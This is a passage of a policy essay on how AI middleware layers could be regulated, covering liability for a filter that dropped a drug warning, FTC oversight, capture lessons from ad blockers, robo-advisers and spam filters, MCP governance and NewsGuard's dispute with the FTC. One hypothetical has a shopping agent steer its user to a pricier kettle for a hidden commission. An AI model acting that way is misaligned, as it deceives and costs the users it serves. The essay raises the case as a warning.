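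Running the filter entirely on the user's computer avoids most of these duties, because the maker never receives the data. But without a copy of the original answer, neither the woman nor the maker can prove whether it contained a warning. The filter could store the original and filtered answers on her computer for a few months, which would preserve the evidence and protect her privacy.

### Would the Federal Trade Commission help?

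Zuckerman and Brickman want the FTC to police middleware under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. After investigating, the FTC could close the case, settle, bring a complaint before its own administrative judge or sue in federal court.

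Zuckerman and Brickman's test case is Grayjay, an app that combines videos from eight platforms into one feed and strips out YouTube's ads. Viewers gain control and YouTube faces more competition, but YouTube and the people who make the videos lose money. The FTC could decide either way. Zuckerman and Brickman are sceptical of Grayjay, mainly because it uses videos without their creators' consent.

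The ibuprofen filter would be an easier case. The injury was substantial, the woman had no way to avoid a danger she couldn't see, and the benefit of a shorter answer doesn't outweigh a hospital stay. The FTC could order the maker to preserve warnings, which would protect future users.

It would be much less useful to the woman herself, because Section 5 gives individuals no right to sue, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of winning money for consumers. Zuckerman and Brickman's proposal is better at reassuring developers. It would pair oversight with a list of protected uses, such as privacy, accessibility for blind or deaf people, and control over ranking. They hope that clearer rules would attract investors who now fear that a platform's lawsuit will shut down a new product.

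### Too much liability or too little

Strict liability could make independent layers too expensive for anyone but large companies to offer. Even $1,000 a year for insurance would nearly quadruple the cost of running the For You feed, and defending a single injury lawsuit would cost far more. But if Congress gave every layer broad immunity, the woman who had only asked for shorter answers would have to pay for her own hospital stay.

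The dilemma is real for medicine but much weaker for most uses that middleware's supporters care about. A union's assistant that argues for a higher minimum wage may be biased or wrong, but it doesn't cause an injury that product liability covers. The European directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Strict liability would therefore fall mainly on layers that deal with health, machinery and similar dangers, where hobbyists should perhaps be cautious anyway. A person could still sue for defamation if a layer falsely accused them of a crime.

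Strict liability also doesn't guarantee compensation. If the maker is a two-person company with no insurance, the woman can collect no more than the company owns. Lawmakers could require insurance for high-stakes layers, as they do for cars. But insurers have little experience of how often such products hurt people, and some are becoming less willing to cover them. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

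Testing could give insurers the information they lack. A certifier could run a filter on a thousand medical answers containing known warnings and count how many survive. That test would be cheap, objective and easy to repeat after each model update. Political balance would be harder to certify. Certification has also attracted interest as a defence against capture, but it tends to favour established firms, and a certifier that demanded months of paperwork would exclude small makers as effectively as a lawsuit.

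A safe harbour would limit makers' liability if they took specified precautions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain documentation. The Act would not cover this case, because the woman isn't a professional and received the answer directly, not through someone with medical training.

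A safe harbour for layers should require safeguards that would have prevented her injury. The filter would have to keep safety warnings, show clearly that it had shortened the answer, save the original on the user's device and pass a basic test, and its maker would have to fix reported faults quickly. Model providers could make this much easier by labelling warnings in a form other software can recognise. In return, the maker would be liable only for negligence, which a modest insurance policy would cover.

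This arrangement may fail to compensate people for injuries that nobody thought to test for. If a certified filter kept every warning but garbled a dose, the woman would have to prove that its maker was careless despite following the rules, and she might lose. Lawmakers could cover such cases with a compensation fund, paid for by a small levy on insured layers. The United States already does something similar for vaccine injuries, with a tax of 75 cents on most doses.

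## Who could capture the middleware itself?

The company behind the ibuprofen filter was careless, but it was trying to give its users what they had asked for. Suppose a painkiller manufacturer offers it money to keep one brand's name in every shortened answer. Users would probably notice nothing, and a two-person company with server bills might accept. Capture happens when an intermediary meant to serve users starts serving someone else, such as a platform, an advertiser, a funder or a government. A captured layer would be worse than no layer in one respect, because users would trust it to be on their side.

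### Four earlier tools that worked for users

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, looked for warnings in the history of four technologies that promised to act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. They chose cases with different outcomes and used existing research to reconstruct the turning points in each. They asked who had made the important choices and whether outsiders could have challenged those choices.

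They sort these choices into three dimensions. The infrastructural dimension is what a tool runs on, such as a browser or an API. The epistemic dimension is what the tool can determine, and how. The teleological dimension is the tool's purpose, including its default settings and fees. A spam filter, for example, needs a mail server to run on, a way of recognising spam, and a definition of spam.

| Tool | How it began | What changed | Where that left users |
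|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Volunteers kept public lists of what to block | An industry group defined unacceptable ads, and Google limited what blockers can do in Chrome | Full blocking on Firefox, weaker blocking on Chrome |
| Recommender systems | Platforms suggested items related to a search or purchase | Platforms began ranking by watch time and other behaviour | Users never had a say in the goal, though EU law now requires some disclosure and an option without profiling |
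| Robo-advisers | Small savers got cheap, diversified investments | Many firms also earned money from their own funds and from customers' idle cash | Regulators can challenge the firms, which still control the questionnaires and defaults |
| Spam filters | Volunteers ran blocklists that any mail operator could use | Large email companies trained private filters on data only they had | Much less spam, and very little power to challenge a filter |

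Gamba and colleagues call the common pattern "depoliticization", in which a choice that people could argue about becomes a technical setting, and eventually few people remember that anyone chose it.

Spam filtering is the clearest example. In the late 1990s, volunteer groups such as Spamhaus published lists of addresses that sent junk mail. The lists sometimes blocked whole ranges of addresses, including innocent senders, and critics complained of "digital redlining". But they could complain in public, ask for removal, or persuade mail operators to use a different list. Then criminals began sending spam through networks of hijacked home computers, and the lists could not keep up. Gmail and other large services trained filters on huge amounts of mail. M3AAWG, the main industry group that coordinates standards, restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private.

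Inboxes are far cleaner as a result. But the publisher of a small newsletter that lands in the junk folder may never learn why, and the readers have nowhere to appeal. Gamba and colleagues conclude that individual results can improve while people's collective power to challenge decisions collapses. Masnick took email as his model for social media because unhappy users can move to another provider. They still can, but their messages to Gmail users then have to get past Gmail's filter.

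The comparison doesn't show that cleaner inboxes required this loss of power, as its authors acknowledge. There is also a good argument for keeping some filtering rules secret, since spammers can read public ones too. Four hand-picked cases can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. Most people would presumably choose a clean inbox over the right to argue about the filter. They would miss that right only if the filter began making choices they disliked, and by then it might be hard to recover.

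### Selling a way through the filter

Most ad blockers relied on EasyList, a public list of blocking rules that a few volunteers maintained with suggestions from users. The best-known blocker, Adblock Plus, had about 100 million users by the late 2010s, according to one estimate. It was free, so Eyeo, the German company behind it, needed another source of income.

In 2011 Eyeo introduced the Acceptable Ads programme. It wrote criteria for unobtrusive advertising, covering size, placement, animation and labelling, and Adblock Plus began letting through ads that met them by default, though users could turn this off. Most advertisers took part free. Under Eyeo's terms, advertisers that gained more than 10 million ad views a month from the programme owed it 30% of the extra revenue.

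Eyeo was now paid by companies whose ads its users had installed the software to avoid. It made money from each user who kept the default setting, and would have made more with looser criteria. It had this incentive even if it sincerely believed in better advertising. The German courts upheld both the blocking and the fees. The argument then moved from whether users could block ads to which formats qualified and what advertisers should pay. A committee later took charge of the criteria, but Gamba and colleagues note that the companies it regulated also funded it.

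The programme had a reasonable case, because many websites depend on advertising. In field experiments at *Forbes*, locking out readers who used ad blockers reduced engagement, while a softer approach kept more readers and gradually persuaded some to allow ads. A compromise may have been good for the web. But Eyeo set the terms and took a share of the money, and most of the users it claimed to represent never made a decision about the programme.

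The same could happen to an AI agent that shops for its user. Suppose someone asks for a kettle and the agent finds two equally good ones. One costs $34, and the other costs $40 and pays the agent's maker a $4 commission. If the agent recommends the second, the customer gets a good kettle but unknowingly overpays by $6. Over a million such purchases, users would overpay by $6 million, with no product defect to alert them.

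Robo-advisers show how hard it is to catch a service that favours its own firm. A typical one asks a few questions, puts the customer in a risk category and buys a matching set of funds. Audits between 2018 and 2020 found that some questions had no effect on the category, and that firms could choose quite different investments for customers in the same category. Defaults also had a large effect. People who had previously held only shares stayed at one service's default of 50% shares, and beginners were the least likely to change it. Many firms also sold their own funds or earned interest on customers' uninvested cash. Each recommendation could meet the legal test of suitability even if the selection as a whole favoured the firm.

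### Changing the browser under every blocker

Google sells more online advertising than any other company and makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. In 2019 it announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions, which it enforced in stages over the following years without banning any ad blocker.

Under the old rules, an extension could inspect each request as a web page made it, such as a request for an ad from another company's server, and cancel it. The programmer could use any method to decide which requests to cancel. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, limited in number and complexity, and Chrome applies them. A blocker can still stop a known advertising server, but it has much less freedom to react to something new.

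Google gave two reasons. The old interface gave sweeping powers to every extension, including malicious ones, and Chrome can apply a fixed set of rules faster than it can run an extension's own code on every request. Both reasons have some merit. One long study found that about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking resources went unused in typical browsing, which wasted computing power, especially on phones. The EFF replied that malicious extensions can still spy on a user's traffic under the new rules, while blockers have lost much of their ability to intervene. Developers disagree about how much blocking has suffered in practice. Google may have been sincere, but it had a large commercial interest in the outcome and made the decision itself.

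Firefox kept the old interface, so uBlock Origin, a free blocker that refused to join Acceptable Ads, still works fully there. Brave, a browser based on the same code as Chrome, applies the volunteers' lists without an extension. Gamba and colleagues treat this as close to a controlled comparison, because the lists and their maintainers were the same and only the browser differed. The comparison is good evidence that a filter's independence depends on the software beneath it. Firefox is a limited solution, though, because it accounts for less than a tenth of browsing.

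The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest equivalent to the extension interface for AI layers. Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Anyone can read the standard, run it and propose changes, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the budget, strategic investments and membership rules. Its seats go to the top-paying members: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

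Gamba and colleagues object that users and public-interest groups have no formal standing in this structure, and that someone harmed by a change to the standard has no procedure for contesting it. They point out that other bodies have done better. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards, directs that decisions favour end users when interests conflict. The World Wide Web Consortium ranks users above the people who write web pages or build browsers. Gamba and colleagues also worry about how quickly MCP went from release to an industry foundation, which took 13 months, whereas EasyList ran for five years before Acceptable Ads.

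Their claim that membership tier decides the outcomes is too strong for the protocol itself. They say the board handles money and membership, and when Anthropic donated MCP, it said the project would keep control of its technical direction. But many MCP maintainers work for AI companies, and technical choices can matter a lot to outsiders. The July 2026 decision to discourage sampling, which lets outside servers use the host's model, may well have been sensible engineering, but a union that had built its service on sampling could have commented publicly and had no way to appeal.

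The standard may also not cover the choices that affect users most. Most people use agents on their provider's servers. The provider decides which outside services those agents can reach, and it would keep that control even if MCP's governance were perfectly democratic.

### When the government dislikes the ratings

NewsGuard, Fukuyama's favourite example of middleware, also sells its ratings to advertisers, who use them to decide where to run their ads. This service isn't middleware in the narrow sense, because neither the news site nor its readers chose it. A site with a low rating can lose income even if its readers have never heard of NewsGuard. Some conservatives say the ratings are biased against them.

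The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in November 2024 Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, told technology companies that NewsGuard belonged to a "censorship cartel". The same month Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused it of leading advertising boycotts that might violate antitrust law. In May 2025 the FTC, under Ferguson, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records dating back to 2018, including journalistic material and the identities of its employees. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, and the FTC asked for more.

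The FTC also affected NewsGuard through its customers. When it approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, it imposed a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In April 2026 it settled with three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The law firm Proskauer's *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk* explains that the restrictions cover journalistic standards "established by a third party", which fairly describes what NewsGuard sells. The agencies did not admit liability, and they can still follow such standards if a client explicitly asks.

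The FTC describes this as ordinary antitrust enforcement. It alleges that the six largest agencies colluded to impose common "brand safety" rules, which cut off advertising to disfavoured political views. The sixth, Havas, has agreed to a similar order. Competitors who agree on whom not to fund may well be breaking the law, whatever their politics, but because the agencies settled, no court has tested the claim. When it refused to cancel its demand for records, the FTC also denied retaliating against NewsGuard and said it had already accepted most of the company's answers.

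Other evidence suggests that politics played a part. In its petition against the demand, NewsGuard (2026) notes that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. NewsGuard picked these pairs itself, but they are some evidence against simple partisan bias. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, received a similar demand, which a judge blocked in August 2025 after finding it retaliatory. The FTC appealed, then moved to drop its appeal in April 2026, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

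NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, alleging violations of the First and Fourth Amendments. On 16 April the FTC told the court that it had dropped the demand because the new settlements had made the records unnecessary. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* celebrated the withdrawal, but the restrictions on the agencies remain, and NewsGuard says they do it more damage than the demand did. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court heard the case on 6 October (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026), and the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the company had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The court had not ruled by early December.

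The FTC put pressure on the customers who provide NewsGuard's revenue, and didn't need to act against the browser extension that readers install. Any middleware provider that depends on a few large buyers is vulnerable to the same pressure. NewsGuard has kept rating news sites, so this is better evidence of attempted capture than of successful capture. A company with fewer resources might have quietly raised some scores.

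The FTC would also register agents under Warner's bills and police middleware under Zuckerman and Brickman's proposal. In July 2026 it sought comments on a draft policy about the accuracy of AI answers. Masnick argues in Techdirt that the policy would let the FTC punish AI companies for "woke" answers. A union's layer that openly argues for a higher minimum wage should have a good defence against a charge of deception, because it isn't deceiving anyone who chose it for that reason. A layer advertised as neutral would be easier to attack.

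### Whoever pays the bills

Philanthropy concentrates influence in fewer hands than advertising does, though it seems a cleaner source of money. Hogg and colleagues point out that Jack Dorsey was a major early funder of both Bluesky and Nostr, another open social network, and that the billionaire Frank McCourt backs a third through Project Liberty. They warn of "improper oligarchic influence over discourse", but think a rich founder can jump-start a service that others later control. Bluesky carried on after Dorsey left its board in 2024, which supports the second point.

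A donor who funds an open protocol has limited control over how people use it, but a donor who pays the staff of a ratings service could influence every rating. Cooperatives, which their users own, and benefit corporations, which must pursue goals besides profit, are two ways to avoid this influence, though both still need money to start.

Firefox has the same problem. It is the best option for avoiding Google's rules for extensions, but its maker, Mozilla, gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. As far as anyone knows, Google has not used these payments to make Firefox weaken its ad blocking.

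### Would a duty of loyalty help?

Whitt wants personal AI agents to owe their users duties of care and loyalty, much as a trustee does, and calls companies that accept these duties "net fiduciaries". Whitt expects agents without these duties to become double agents. Legislation could impose the duties, or companies could accept them voluntarily.

For an agent that earns commission on a kettle, loyalty might mean disclosing the commission or refusing it. Disclosure is cheaper but probably weak. In research on robo-advisers, explanations that firms gave to satisfy the law sometimes raised customers' trust without improving their understanding. Refusing commission works better, but then somebody else has to pay for the service. Britain banned commission on new investment advice at the end of 2012, and advisers began charging clients directly. Some people with small savings then found advice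 too expensive. Similarly, people who can pay might get loyal agents, while everyone else gets free ones that earn commission.

A court or regulator would decide what loyalty requires. Robo-advisers already had legal duties to their clients when the audits found problems with their defaults and fund choices, so a duty alone isn't enough. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment firms, proposed extending its rules on conflicts of interest to the algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry objected. If one agency enforces the duty, whoever controls that agency can enforce it selectively, favoring friends and punishing enemies. Letting users sue as well would spread that power, but they would need evidence.

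Gamba and colleagues therefore want outsiders, including public bodies, to be able to read the record of which tools an agent called and what data it sent. That would expose a hidden commission, but also the user's purchases, illnesses and travel, perhaps to the same government that targeted NewsGuard. Auditors could avoid most of this exposure by running test accounts with invented users, or by reading only the records that people volunteer.

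### Certificates and minimum scores

Hogg and colleagues suggest scoring social media middleware on how far it brings divided groups together. A provider might need a minimum score to operate, or get a larger share of the platform's revenue for a higher score. Users who picked a low-scoring service would see a warning. A provider that kept scoring badly could lose its certificate, and platforms could then exclude it. This would give companies a reason to compete on something other than attention.

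They acknowledge the problem of who sets the scores, and for the most disputed questions they suggest asking a representative group of citizens to deliberate. That is probably the best option, because technical standards bodies have little expertise in social values and industry groups have their own interests. But somebody would still have to choose the question, brief the participants and turn their answer into a formula.

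Chrome already enforces a minimum standard for advertising. Google co-founded the Coalition for Better Ads with advertising and publishing groups, and in 2017 the coalition used consumer surveys to decide which formats were unacceptable. Since 2019 Chrome has filtered out ads that break the coalition's rules, whether or not the user has a blocker. This spares people some of the worst ads. However, neither consumer groups nor the volunteers who maintain filter lists had formal representation in the coalition, and it had no independent review. Google helped write the rules for a market in which it is the largest seller, and it enforces them through its own browser.

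A certifier can also fail by being too lenient with its customers. TrustArc, which Hogg and colleagues list among existing models, was once called TRUSTe and awarded privacy seals to websites that paid for them. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

Certification makes most sense where people agree on the right answer, as when it measures how many drug warnings get through a filter. It makes less sense for a score for bringing people together, because a union's assistant would do badly on it, and so would many campaigns that later generations admire. If the state required a minimum score, it would be deciding which political filters people may use, which is what Fukuyama's group wanted to avoid.

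### Rules that anyone can copy

Users don't have to trust rule writers as much when the rules are open. Anyone could read EasyList to see what it blocked, and anyone who disagreed could fork it by copying the list and maintaining a different version. Disputes took place in public, and a maintainer who put personal gain ahead of users would risk losing them to a fork.

uBlock Origin exists because of this. Its developer, Raymond Hill, handed an earlier blocker called uBlock to somebody else in 2015, then continued with a separate version. The company behind another blocker, AdBlock, later bought uBlock, which joined Acceptable Ads. People who had switched to Hill's version were unaffected.

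Openness has drawbacks. A few volunteers controlled EasyList in practice, and mistakes could stay on the list for weeks or months. Most users never read the rules, so they depend on the few people who do. A copy is useful only if a platform will run it, which is why Manifest V3 hurt the open blockers more than the ones that had made a deal with advertisers.

An AI layer made of written instructions is easy to copy, so publishing the instructions helps protect it from capture. If a civic group published its prompt for balanced answers on the minimum wage and a party donor later influenced it, a rival could restore the old version in minutes. Copying works less well for a layer that relies on another company's model to judge answers, because the model isn't in the published text and its owner can change it. It also works less well for a layer that stores memories, since users can't easily move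 years of history to the copy.

### A right to object

Gamba and colleagues also want formal ways to challenge a decision, but they treat these as secondary because they think a right to object achieves little unless outsiders can see what a tool is doing and can run an alternative on something the platform doesn't control. Their model for these formal rights is the SEC, which must serve the public interest, invite comments on new rules and defend them in court. They want the Agentic AI Foundation to give users and public-interest groups formal standing and let them contest changes to MCP that would harm users.

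Giving users a seat would make it harder to narrow what outside tools can do without defending the decision. But it is unclear who could speak for a billion users. Consumer groups depend on grants, some from technology companies or their founders, and a company could set up a friendly group of its own. The users' seat might then make decisions the industry had already made look legitimate. It would help to publish each representative's funding, limit their terms, and let any affected person object directly.

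Formal rules also leave room for evasion. EU law required investment firms to show how they assess a customer's appetite for risk, and firms complied but kept their discretion through the wording of questionnaires and the choice of defaults. Similarly, a foundation that reviewed every change to MCP could miss a provider quietly dropping an outside service from its directory, so providers would have to give reasons for such removals too.

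Courts are the strongest channel, because they can overrule the government as well as a company. Media Matters got its injunction within about three months, but NewsGuard has spent far longer without one, and a volunteer who runs a Bluesky labeler in the evenings could hardly have produced 41,000 pages of documents. A procedure for challenging changes to MCP would have to take little enough time and money for that volunteer to use it. For example, the maintainers could be required to answer a written objection within a month, and a panel that the foundation's members don't appoint could review the answer.
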